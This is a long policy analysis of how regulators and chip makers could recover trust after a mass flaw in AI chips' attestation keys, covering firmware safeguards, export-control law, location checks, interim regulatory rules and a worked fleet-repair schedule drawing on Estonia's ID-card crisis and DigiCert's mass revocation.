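The closest case may be a critical flaw in the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. The flaw, in a component called SROOT, could let privileged users access protected areas of the chip, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council. The DGX Spark uses a different chip from Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

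The second flaw in the table also shows why a verifier should check more than whether a version is officially supported. In August 2025, Nvidia's release notes required Hopper firmware 1.8.0 for confidential computing with one GPU, which was already newer than the affected versions. For Blackwell, the same notes listed 1.2.0, which the September record listed as vulnerable. An operator who installed exactly the listed versions would have been exposed to this flaw on Blackwell but not on Hopper.

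Installing a fix can also be difficult. In *VBIOS update on H100 (Intel TDX + H100)*, a user describes an H100 whose VBIOS was too old for confidential computing. The update tool from HPE, the server maker, didn't recognise the card. Driver updates avoid this problem, but Nvidia maintains several series of drivers at once, so it can be hard to tell which versions are safe. After the 2026 bulletin, an operator listed five driver versions across a mixed fleet in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* and asked which were safe, a question that a single SVN would have answered.

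### Features of a chip that can recover

The failures of CPUs and the gaps in Nvidia's documents point to five features that would make an AI chip easier to recover.

| Feature | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation keys that depend on every security-relevant firmware component | A stolen key keeps working after the fix, or old firmware passes itself off as new | The chip needs new certificates after each update, from the maker or from its own identity key |
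| Rollback protection in hardware | An operator reloads flawed firmware to extract a secret | The operator can't undo a faulty update, and the chip has a limited number of fuses |
| A root secret that updatable firmware can use but not read or alter | A firmware flaw exposes the keys for every future version | The maker can't correct mistakes in the hardware that guards the secret |
| A second, independent root key | The first root key leaks | More circuitry, and a second key to certify and protect at the factory |
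| Proof of what the chip is computing, signed by the chip itself | A flaw in the host CPU makes the GPU's work unverifiable | The chip has to measure the software it runs, which adds to the code that must be free of flaws |

The first three depend on each other. Keys that change with the firmware are no help if an operator can reload old firmware and use it to reach the root secret, as with AMD's Milan processors.

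The second root key should stay locked until a signed command activates it and permanently disables the first. The maker would certify both public keys at the factory, so a verifier could recognise the second one without trusting anything the chip had signed with the first.

Its value depends on how independent the two keys really are. Let *p* be the chance that a key leaks during the chip's life, and *c* the chance that whatever exposes the first key exposes the second too. If the second key otherwise has the same chance *p* of leaking, the chance of losing both is

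*p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*).

If *p* is 10%, the chance of losing both keys is 1% when they are fully independent. It rises to 5.5% if half of the attacks that expose the first key also expose the second. Two keys in the same set of fuses, behind the same security processor, could easily leak together, in which case the second would add cost but little protection.

### The power to disable every chip

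These features give whoever controls them power over chips that belong to other people. Whoever can revoke or update every chip in an emergency may also be able to disable them all, whether by mistake, for their own ends or because a government orders it. Anyone who steals the signing keys would have the same power.

With Nvidia's current GPUs, revocation stops verifiers from trusting a chip but doesn't necessarily stop the chip from working. In confidential mode, the driver blocks work until the GPU is marked as ready. Nvidia's attestation software can mark it after a successful check, but according to Nvidia's release notes, users can also do so manually. The operator can also turn confidential mode off. Revocation would stop a chip from running if the law or the hardware required a valid attestation report first.

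Control over firmware is more dangerous. Firmware with a valid signature could make a chip useless, and rollback protection would then prevent the operator from restoring the previous version. The operator currently decides when to install an update, which limits this power but also means nobody can force the operator to install a fix.

One safeguard is to require several organisations to approve each firmware release or mass revocation. Suppose five organisations hold signing keys and any three must agree. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker controls three or more is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single signer. The arrangement can also work when some signers are absent. If each has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that fewer than three can respond is about 0.9%.

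These figures would be far too optimistic if all five signers had to obey the same government. Signers in rival countries would be more independent, but one bloc might refuse to approve a fix that the other needed.

A public log could list every firmware release and revocation, and chips could reject any firmware missing from it. The log wouldn't prevent abuse, but it would make it hard to target one customer in secret. The maker could also release an update to a small part of the fleet first, so that a faulty version would disable hundreds of chips instead of a million. Both precautions take time, and chips that haven't been updated stay vulnerable in the meantime.

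Revocation and firmware updates therefore need different rules. A temporary hold on a certificate can take effect quickly with few approvals, because the maker can lift a mistaken hold and the chips can keep working in the meantime. Firmware that an operator can't remove should require more signers and a gradual release, even in an emergency.

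## What a regulator can rely on while chip reports are in doubt

As of early December 2026, US law does not require AI chips to send a regulator signed reports about where they are or what they are running. A regulator that depends on such reports is still a proposal, though Congress, the US Commerce Department and Nvidia have each taken steps towards one.

### What the law requires so far

The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal whether smugglers have taken exported AI chips to countries such as China. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.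 Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one or released the final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) had warned in November that the bill's future was uncertain.

The most recent public text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) from June, gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip sent abroad. A location check over the internet would count, as would periodic inspections or signed statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips. Commerce could therefore carry out the law without using attestation reports.

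The text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, and it exempts chips inside the United States. It also doesn't cover CPUs, and a flaw in a CPU could undermine reports about the GPUs that depend on that CPU.

The March version of the Chip Security Act, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required Commerce to make companies report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be. Under the June version, Commerce "may" require this. Both versions give companies a reasonable time, with no fixed length, to check or repair the mechanism.

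In November, Commerce's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced its newest rule, which covers remote access to chips. Chips in a data centre anywhere in the world now need a licence if the data centre gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. US-headquartered companies are exempt, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the exemption as subject to reporting. Exporters must keep records of how data centres check their customers. A flaw in the chips wouldn't damage these records, but the records can't show what the chips are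 computing.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce never enforced and has now rescinded, came closer to requiring proof from the chips. It made one kind of export authorisation conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, and named timed location checks as one way to do this, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

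Nvidia has the closest thing to a working system. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A program on each server sends readings to Nvidia, and on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips it adds attestation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has disclosed no penalties.

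Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If the licence check relied on attestation, a flaw like Foreshadow could determine which chips are allowed to work.

### Location checks depend on the same keys

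In a timed location check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time *t*, the distance *d* to whatever replied is at most

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres.

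The reply's timing limits where it could have come from, and its signature identifies the chip that sent it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Grunewald on the signature, which uses a GPU's ability to prove its identity cryptographically. If someone steals the chip's key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer with it while the chip is in China, and the check would place the chip in Malaysia.

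Writers on chip governance disagree about how much this matters. In an early proposal for on-chip verification, the think tank CNAS (January 2024) argued that a TEE's security properties let a verifier trust that nobody has faked the information the TEE provides. The attacks on Intel and AMD processors since then have made this unsafe to assume in general. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they still deter smuggling because a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* opposes the bill, partly because some location methods are easy to fake and the technology is untested at scale.

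The deterrence argument depends on the kind of flaw. If an attacker can steal keys with software alone, thousands of forgeries may cost little more than one. Even a physical attack may cost too little to deter anyone. If a technician took two hours per chip at $50 an hour, stealing 10,000 keys would cost $1 million in labour, while the chips would cost $250 million at $25,000 each. The number of people who would have to take part and keep quiet may be a better deterrent.

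IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using timed checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks wrong. This saves inspectors' time while the keys are secure. Once someone can forge replies, nothing looks wrong at cheating sites, so inspectors need another way to choose which sites to visit.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, also from IAPS, proposes combining timed checks with a central register of chips, and estimates that the software checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* argues that no single technique protects chips well enough, and recommends several layers, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips. After a mass flaw, the remaining layers help only if they don't use the same keys as the layer that failed.

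### Slow operators and dishonest ones

A cloud provider normally wants its machines repaired, because customers may leave if it can't show that the machines are safe. A regulated AI company may prefer to leave its machines vulnerable, because it could use an unpatched machine or a stolen key to run a forbidden training job and report a harmless one, or to sell chips abroad and report that it still has them.

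Late installation of the fix is therefore weak evidence of cheating in the first weeks, and stronger evidence later. Suppose five of 100 supervised companies are cheating, and all five put off the fix. When half of the 95 honest companies have installed it, about 10% of the late companies are cheating. When 95% of the honest companies have installed it, the share is about 51%.

Prompt repair shows that a company's machines can now produce better evidence, but it doesn't clear the company of earlier wrongdoing, because a careful cheat would also install the fix on time to avoid attention.

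Recovery may also reveal that chips are missing. If a company secretly sold a chip and kept a copy of its attestation key, that copy stops working once verifiers require a new key. The company might then claim that the chip broke. If a site that usually reports 50 chip failures a month suddenly reports 400, the regulator should ask to see the broken chips.

### Who hears about the flaw first

Warning large operators in confidence about an ordinary flaw makes sense because it lets them prepare. But if the flaw puts chip reports in doubt, the warning would also tell a dishonest operator that it could forge reports while the regulator still accepted them. Researchers told Intel about ÆPIC Leak eight months before the public learned of it, and a dishonest operator warned that early could forge many reports in the meantime.

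The regulator should therefore hear about the vulnerability before the operators do. It can use the time to save a dated copy of its chip records, collect power readings from electricity suppliers and make some surprise inspections. It shouldn't suddenly inspect every site, because operators might guess the reason.

Operators still need time to test the fix. The maker could include it in a routine update and withhold details of the flaw, but skilled engineers may work out the flaw by comparing the new firmware with the old. Longer secrecy also leaves honest operators less time to prepare, and anyone who already knows about the flaw can exploit it in the meantime.

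Under an international agreement, a government that learned of the flaw before the others could exploit it against them. All the parties would need to receive the warning at the same time, or a neutral body would need to receive it on their behalf. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* proposes neutral third-party verification authorities for competing countries, and one of these could receive the warning.

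A regulator can't assume that anyone will tell it when chip reports can be forged. The possible reporting duty in Huizenga's text applies when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. A forged report passes that check, so there could be no failure to report. The regulator would need a separate rule requiring chip makers to notify it when they learn that someone can forge reports.

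### Whether existing approvals stand

Once the flaw is public, the regulator has to decide what to do about approvals that relied on chip reports. Reports from the period of exposure no longer prove anything by themselves, but not every approved site was necessarily cheating. Cancelling every approval would shut down honest companies and overwhelm the regulator's inspectors with applications.

The regulator could instead make approvals that relied on chip reports temporary. The remote-access rule gives data centres that were already serving the companies concerned 90 days to get a licence. A regulator could likewise give each site 90 days to produce new reports or other evidence. Approvals that never relied on chip reports could stay as they were.

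The regulator should be stricter about anything new. It has little reason to approve a new site based on reports it knows anyone can forge. It should also stop companies from moving chips between sites unless an inspector is present, since each move makes the last reliable record of the chips' locations less useful.

Withdrawing an approval doesn't switch off chips. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would let the government find diverted chips but not disable them. The government would have to rely on penalties and refusing future exports. These threats are strong while a company wants to buy more chips, but weak once it has all it needs.

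### Which sites come first

Inspectors can't visit every site in the first week. A regulator could rank sites by multiplying the number of chips at each by the chance that the operator has diverted them, then dividing by the number of inspector-days a visit requires.

| Site | Chips | Chance of diversion | Inspector-days | Expected diverted chips per inspector-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company with its own guards and a good record | 100,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 25 |
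| A neocloud that nobody has inspected | 20,000 | 5% | 8 | 125 |
| A small reseller with incomplete records | 2,000 | 20% | 2 | 200 |
| A neocloud that inspectors visited last month | 20,000 | 1% | 8 | 25 |

If the regulator is looking for smuggled chips, the smallest site comes first. If it is worried about very large training runs, the uninspected neocloud should come first, because the smallest site's 2,000 chips may be too few to matter.

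Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a site's list is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are gone, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of noticing. If 5% are gone, a sample of about 60 gives the same chance. The sample hardly has to grow with the size of the site, so a site with 100,000 chips is not much harder to check than one with 10,000.

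Inspections work only if the operator can't prepare for them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the Act's "periodic" inspections could follow a predictable schedule, giving operators time to move incriminating equipment. The objection is sound, and it is stronger during a recovery, when every operator knows that inspectors are coming. Inspectors should choose both the sites and the chips at short notice.

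### Evidence that doesn't come from the chips

All of this assumes the regulator has a list of chips to check against. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) observed that neither exporters nor Commerce had a reliable way to know who had AI chips after export. Huizenga's text lets Commerce record each exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. A flaw affecting many chips is another good reason to require it, since a trustworthy list is hard to compile once the chips' own reports are in doubt.

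| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips a site should have, and which ones | Undeclared chips, or whether a listed chip is still there |
| Inspection in person | Which equipment is on the site that day, and visible signs of tampering | What the chips ran last week or will run tomorrow |
| Video inspection | Much the same at lower cost, if the video is genuine | Whether someone staged or generated the video |
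| Power records | Roughly how much electricity the chips used, and when | Which programs ran, or whether a few chips are missing |
| Network records | How much data entered and left, and where it went | The contents of encrypted data, or work that stayed inside the site |
| Seals on equipment | Whether anyone has opened a cabinet since an inspector sealed it | What the chips computed, or whether someone took their keys earlier or by software |
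| Customer records | Who rented the chips, according to the operator | Whether a customer was acting for someone else |
| Staff reporting | Hidden sites, stolen keys and instructions to cheat | Anything at all, if nobody comes forward |

Inspectors have trouble identifying individual chips. A serial number on a case is easy to copy, and the usual way to confirm it, having the chip sign a message, doesn't help if someone else has the key. Inspectors can still count the chips and check that they are the right model, so a company hiding 100 missing chips would need 100 convincing substitutes.

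Power records are better for detecting the removal of many chips than of a few. If a site has 10,000 chips and each uses one kilowatt including cooling, removing 100 of them lowers consumption from 10 megawatts to 9.9, a drop that ordinary changes in workload could hide. If half the chips disappeared, the operator would have to waste about five megawatts to hide the loss. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Readings from the electricity supplier's meter would be more convincing than the operator's own figures.

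Staff may know things that instruments can't measure, but they take a risk by reporting them. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate but not the House, whistleblowers could receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and would be protected from dismissal. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* also describes a 60-day limit for opening an investigation after a credible report. Waiting 60 days would be slow during a 90-day recovery, so the regulator would need a faster route for reports about forged attestation.

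Fleet Intelligence isn't in the table because it isn't independent of the flaw. Its program runs on the operator's own servers, and its attestation depends on the keys that are in doubt.

A regulator can learn a lot from these methods about where chips are, but very little about what they run. A power meter can't distinguish a permitted training job from a forbidden one of the same size. The regulator could ask companies to save records of their work and then repeat a random part of it on a trusted computer. That would confirm that the recorded work is genuine, but a dishonest company could leave a forbidden job out of the records.

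Several kinds of evidence are more useful than one only if a cheat can't falsify them all together. If three independent checks each have a 60% chance of exposing a cheat, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But if all three rely on records from the same operator, the chance may be close to 60%, because one consistent set of false records could defeat them all.

### What nuclear inspectors do after a camera fails

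The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long dealt with a similar loss of evidence. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, then use seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched it between visits. They call this maintaining continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera stops working, the last measurement no longer proves what is there now. Inspectors may be able to rely on a second, independent seal or camera. Otherwise they must verify the material again by counting items, measuring a sample and comparing the results with the operator's accounts.

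A chip regulator can copy much of this. It can start from the last inventory it confirmed without chip reports, check a random sample of it, and investigate any discrepancy. Like the IAEA, it can also use two safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Inspectors can restore confidence in a plutonium stock by measuring it again, because plutonium gives off characteristic radiation even if the records are false. They can't check chips the same way, because a chip's identity depends on a secret key that the attacker may have copied. A new count also wouldn't show what the chips computed during the gap.

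Iran is a closer comparison, because the missing knowledge concerned manufactured equipment. In 2022, Iran removed IAEA cameras, including those monitoring workshops that made centrifuge parts. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and some of their main components, and could not re-establish it. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but not the parts it might have made and stored elsewhere. A regulator that lost track of chips during a long recovery could face the same permanent uncertainty.

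### Comparing three interim rules

Until the chips can produce reliable reports again, the regulator has to decide how to treat each site. It could accept the site's reports conditionally, for example in return for a promise to install the fix by a certain date. It could accept them only with other evidence, such as an inspection. Or it could treat the site as unverified, whatever its reports contain.

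Each rule risks accepting a dishonest site or penalising an honest one. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 sites, a site without approval has to stop the supervised work, and penalising an honest site costs $2 million a month. Conditions alone expose 10% of dishonest sites and wrongly exclude 1% of honest ones. Requiring other evidence exposes 80% of dishonest sites but excludes 10% of honest ones, for instance because no inspector is free, and the checks cost $200,000 per site each month.

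| Situation | Accept with conditions | Accept only with other evidence | Treat as unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dishonest sites, each causing $40 million of harm a month | $182 million | $79 million | $190 million |
| 1 dishonest site, causing $40 million of harm a month | $38 million | $48 million | $198 million |
| 5 dishonest sites, each causing $400 million of harm a month | $1,802 million | $439 million | $190 million |

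In the first row, conditions alone leave an average of 4.5 dishonest sites in operation, at a cost of $180 million, and excluding honest sites adds about $2 million. Using other evidence is the cheapest rule in that row, but it is not worth its cost when cheating is rare. When one missed cheat could do enormous harm, the regulator should trust no site until it has better evidence.

The regulator could vary its rule by site size, treating sites large enough for the most dangerous training runs as unverified, requiring other evidence from medium-sized sites, and conditionally accepting reports from small ones. It could also judge the number of chips a site reports separately from what the site reports running on them. After a successful inspection, it might accept the number but still treat the site's claims about what the chips run as unverified.

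The third column is misleading if the regulator can't force an unverified site to stop work. An honest company would probably stop and bear the cost, while a dishonest one might keep working, so the strictest rule could do more harm than requiring other evidence.

### What emergency airworthiness directives can teach

Aviation regulators regularly impose rules on an entire fleet at short notice. When they find an urgent danger, they can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, which bars airlines from flying the affected aircraft unless they follow its instructions. The directive may require a repair before the next flight or allow flights to continue under conditions, depending on the danger.

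The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on conditions for continued use. After a crash in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines three days to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and the fleet kept flying. This measure depended on pilots recognising and correcting the fault in time. A second aircraft crashed in March 2019, and the agency grounded the fleet three days later.

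The European Union Aviation Safety Agency took the stricter approach in November 2025, when Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on some A320-family aircraft. Airlines had to fix about 6,000 affected aircraft before their next normal flight. Most needed only a return to earlier software, and airlines updated the great majority within days. Airlines could manage the strict rule because the fix was ready and quick to install. A chip regulator could seldom count on that if the fix had to wait for board makers, and some chips with strict rollback protection couldn't return to earlier firmware at all.

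The European directive also allowed a few flights without passengers so that aircraft could reach a workshop. An AI regulator could make a similar exception by letting unverified machines run only to install the fix and attest again. US rules let airlines propose another way to achieve the same level of safety. A company that can't update its chips could likewise offer to put them under seal and admit inspectors, subject to the regulator's approval.

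Aviation regulators have two advantages over a regulator of AI chips: airlines don't normally profit from keeping a dangerous fault, and a mechanic can examine the aircraft without relying on reports from the faulty part. The chip regulator should therefore borrow the legal form of the airworthiness directive, with its immediate effect and specific exceptions, but not accept an operator's signature as proof of compliance.

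## Bringing a whole chip fleet back: a worked schedule

Interim checks are expensive, so a regulator needs to estimate how long it will rely on them. There is no public record of anyone replacing the keys on a whole fleet of AI chips in an emergency. Estonia did something similar with its identity cards in 2017, and in 2024 DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, had to revoke more than 83,000 of them within days.

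### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to online services and sign documents. On 30 August 2017, researchers warned the government about ROCA, a flaw in chips made by Infineon that could let an attacker compute a card's private key from its public key. The flaw affected around 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

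The authority released an update on 25 October, 56 days after the warning. Its *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says the damage would have been much worse if the cards' firmware had not already included several cryptographic libraries. Holders could get new keys without replacing their cards, either from a home computer or at a police service point. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that signatures made before the flaw became known kept their value because Estonia time-stamps them.

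Mass renewal began on 31 October and ran into technical problems immediately. On 3 November, after researchers had published the flaw, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Over the first weekend, only people who needed their cards for work could renew remotely. This group included about 35,000 people, among them doctors and justice officials, according to the card's website, ID.ee.

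| Period | Cards renewed by the end | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October to 6 November 2017 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 November to 8 December | 327,000 | 6,500 |
| 8 to 22 December | 352,000 | 1,800 |
| 22 December to 28 March 2018 | 471,000 | 1,200 |
| 28 to 31 March | 494,000 | 7,700 |

The authority counted 120,000 updated ID cards after the first weekend (*120 000 ID-cards have been updated*, 2017). Renewals then slowed sharply, and in late December about 220,000 of the cards used electronically that year still needed new certificates (*Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed*, 2017). The pace rose sixfold in the last three days, after a notice reminded holders that they would have to pay for a new card if they missed the deadline (*ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night*, 2018).

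On 1 April, the government permanently revoked the remaining certificates. *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives their number as almost 300,000, though the authority's other figures imply about 266,000. Around 30,000 of the cards whose certificates were revoked had been used electronically at least once.

Police found 18,000 ID cards that could not be renewed remotely and expected about 10% of remote attempts to fail (ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*). Of the 494,000 renewals, 138,000 took place in person, though some of those people may have preferred to go to a service point (ERR News' *Nearly 300,000 ID card certificates not renewed by March 31 deadline*).

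### DigiCert's 24 hours

DigiCert found that it had left out an underscore in one of the methods it used to check that a customer controlled a web address. The error affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council. Industry rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them.

*DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's public incident report, shows how the plan failed. About 20 hours passed between DigiCert's first public notice and its warning to customers, partly because the team with access to the data wasn't readily available. Some customers mistook the warning for a phishing email. Most customers replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems couldn't finish in a day.

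Alegeus, a healthcare payments company, went to court, citing severe operational disruption (Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug*). On 30 July 2024, a judge temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus' certificates. Less than an hour later, DigiCert decided to allow delays until 3 August.

DigiCert (2024) at first meant to allow delays only in exceptional cases. It told customers to describe their circumstances and give a completion date, or it would revoke their certificates on 31 July. So many applied that the reviewers couldn't separate the exceptional cases from the rest, and on 1 August DigiCert gave everyone who hadn't finished until 3 August. It then revoked all 83,267 certificates, five days after the warning.

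One participant in the public discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling anyone. That would have prevented the many requests, but Google's Chrome team agreed that customers faced real difficulties, with major implications for critical infrastructure. A regulator that refused every old chip report without notice could cause similar damage.

### Choosing the inputs

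This example assumes a flaw in 5 million AI chips, a large part of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. The number of physical chips was probably lower, since one newer chip can equal several H100s. For instance, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s.

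The best figures on maintenance come from Meta. Ding, Gao and colleagues studied nearly a million firmware upgrades there and found that one typically takes one to two hours (*Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters*, 2026). The study covered components such as the BIOS, network cards and disks, but not GPU firmware. Meta updates its GPU clusters using "maintenance trains", taking a small group of servers out of service, installing every update they need, and moving on to the next group (Meta, 2024).

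| Input | Value in the example | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to update | 5 million | 16 million H100 equivalents in operation |
| Time offline per chip | 2 hours | 1 to 2 hours for server firmware |
| Share offline at once | 2% | None for the AI fleet as a whole |
| Updates that fail and need hands-on work | 0.5% | 2.8% to 6.6% of Meta's upgrades missed their time slot |
| Hands-on repairs per day | 1,000 | None |
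| Wait for a fix | 52 days | 52 days, the median BIOS maker's delay |
| Trial before the main update | 7 days | 6 days in Estonia |

The 0.5% is a guess. Meta sends a server for repair if it misses its slot, but Ding and colleagues note that such a server may only be slow. The share that needs a technician could therefore be well below 2.8%.

### From disclosure to the last repair

With 2% of the fleet offline at a time, each wave covers 100,000 chips and the whole fleet takes 50 waves. At two hours each, that is

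50 × 2 = 100 hours,

or just over four days. The fleet loses

5,000,000 × 2 = 10 million chip-hours.

Taking more chips offline at once would finish the waves sooner, but it wouldn't reduce the 10 million, because each chip would still be off for two hours.

If 0.5% of updates fail, 25,000 chips need a technician. At 1,000 a day, the repairs take 25 days. They can start after the first wave, so the waves and the repairs overlap, and the longer of the two determines the finish:

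finish = wait for the fix + trial + the longer of waves and repairs
= 52 + 7 + 25 = 84 days.

Waiting for a fix takes up more than half of the schedule. Once the fix exists, the repairs determine the finish date. The update waves would determine it only if fewer than about one update in 1,200 failed. A failed chip waits about ten days on average for a technician, and this backlog adds around 6 million chip-hours to the 10 million already lost.

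Many more chips could be idle if each server holds eight chips and one failure stops all eight. If failures are independent, about 4% of servers would contain at least one failed chip. That would idle nearly 200,000 chips, most of which had not failed.

The 84 days also leave out boards that get the fix after day 52. Their operators would need later waves.

The next table changes one input at a time.

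| Change | Waves, in days | Repairs, in days | Finish, in days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 25 | 84 |
| The fix is ready on the day of disclosure | 4 | 25 | 32 |
| The fix takes 125 days, as with the slowest BIOS maker | 4 | 25 | 157 |
| Each chip is offline for 4 hours | 8 | 25 | 84 |
| Only 0.5% of chips are offline at once | 17 | 25 | 84 |
| The fleet has 10 million chips | 4 | 50 | 109 |
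| 2.8% of updates need hands-on work | 4 | 140 | 199 |
| 10% do, the rate Estonia expected for remote renewals | 4 | 500 | 559 |
| Technicians repair 5,000 chips a day | 4 | 5 | 64 |
| The waves take 90 days | 90 | 25 | 149 |

In this schedule, doubling the time offline or taking fewer chips offline at once doesn't change the finish date. The failure rate matters far more. If an extra week of trials lowered it from 1% to 0.5%, repairs would take 25 days instead of 50, and the fleet would finish 18 days sooner even with the extra week.

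The last row may be the most realistic for routine work. *PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026) gives 90 days as Meta's target for installing new firmware across its millions of servers. That is more than 20 times as long as the 100 hours above, even though one company controls the whole fleet. Meta can run emergency rollouts, but it doesn't say how fast they are.

### Who goes first

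The trial group should receive the update first and include every combination of chip, server board and firmware. Otherwise, a faulty update could disable a whole product line on the first day. Testing 3,000 chips of one type gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a fault that affects one chip in 1,000.

The first full waves should go to the sites where a forged report could do the most harm, preferably with an inspector present. Estonia instead gave priority to people whose work depended on their cards. A regulator may need to do some of both, for example by reserving a few early places for hospitals that rely on AI systems.

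Each wave should produce about 500 failures. If failures are independent, more than 600 would be very unlikely, so exceeding 600 is a good reason to stop and investigate. Similarly, Meta's trains stop automatically when they run out of spare capacity, and its system withdraws updates that keep failing.

### Why training runs resist interruption

A large training run can use thousands of servers that must stay synchronized, so removing a few can stop the rest. Even a slightly slow server delays the others. After an interruption, the operator has to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat any work done since.

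In a hypothetical run on 20,000 chips, each interruption delays the run by half an hour. If the operator updates 2% of the chips at a time, using spares to keep the run going between waves, there are 50 interruptions.

| Method | Lost to updating | Lost to interruptions | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 small waves | 40,000 | 500,000 | 540,000 |
| One shared shutdown | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

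Google Cloud's *Perform host maintenance for nodes running training and inference workloads* recommends a single period of downtime for training. For inference, in which trained models answer users' requests, it recommends maintaining servers in batches so that most stay available.

The 2% limit should therefore apply to the fleet, not to each site. One wave of 100,000 chips could completely shut down five runs of this size while the other 98% of the fleet kept working.

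An operator may still ask to wait until its training run ends, which could be months away. That would leave one of the largest training jobs in the fleet unverified for most of its duration, though waiting a few hours for the next saved copy is reasonable.

### Deadlines and exemptions that end

Estonia suspended certificates 149 days before revoking them. During the suspension, nobody could use the old keys, but holders could renew from home. After revocation, they had to apply for a new card. A chip regulator could also suspend first and revoke later. The dates here are one possible schedule, based on the 84-day example.

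| Day | Step | Position of a chip that hasn't re-attested |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | The fix comes out and the trial starts | The interim rules apply |
| 59 | Waves start with the highest-risk sites | The interim rules apply until the chip's turn |
| 66 | Verifiers refuse old versions | Suspended unless exempt, but it can return by updating and re-attesting |
| 84 | Technicians finish the last repairs | Suspended unless exempt |
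| 90 | All exemptions end | Suspended |
| 120 | The chip maker revokes the old certificates | It can return only after an inspection in person |

Operators will ask for more time, as DigiCert's customers did. If all 6,807 customers had sent one request, and each request had taken half an hour to review, 85 people would have needed a 40-hour week to review them all. DigiCert had planned to refuse every request, so it had no criteria ready when it changed its mind.

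A regulator should publish its criteria for exemptions before any flaw appears. An exemption could list the chips it covers, the reason, the interim safeguards and the day it ends. Verifiers' software should refuse those chips automatically on that day, because an exemption that lasts until somebody cancels it may last for years. Any extension should need a new application, and none should run past day 90.

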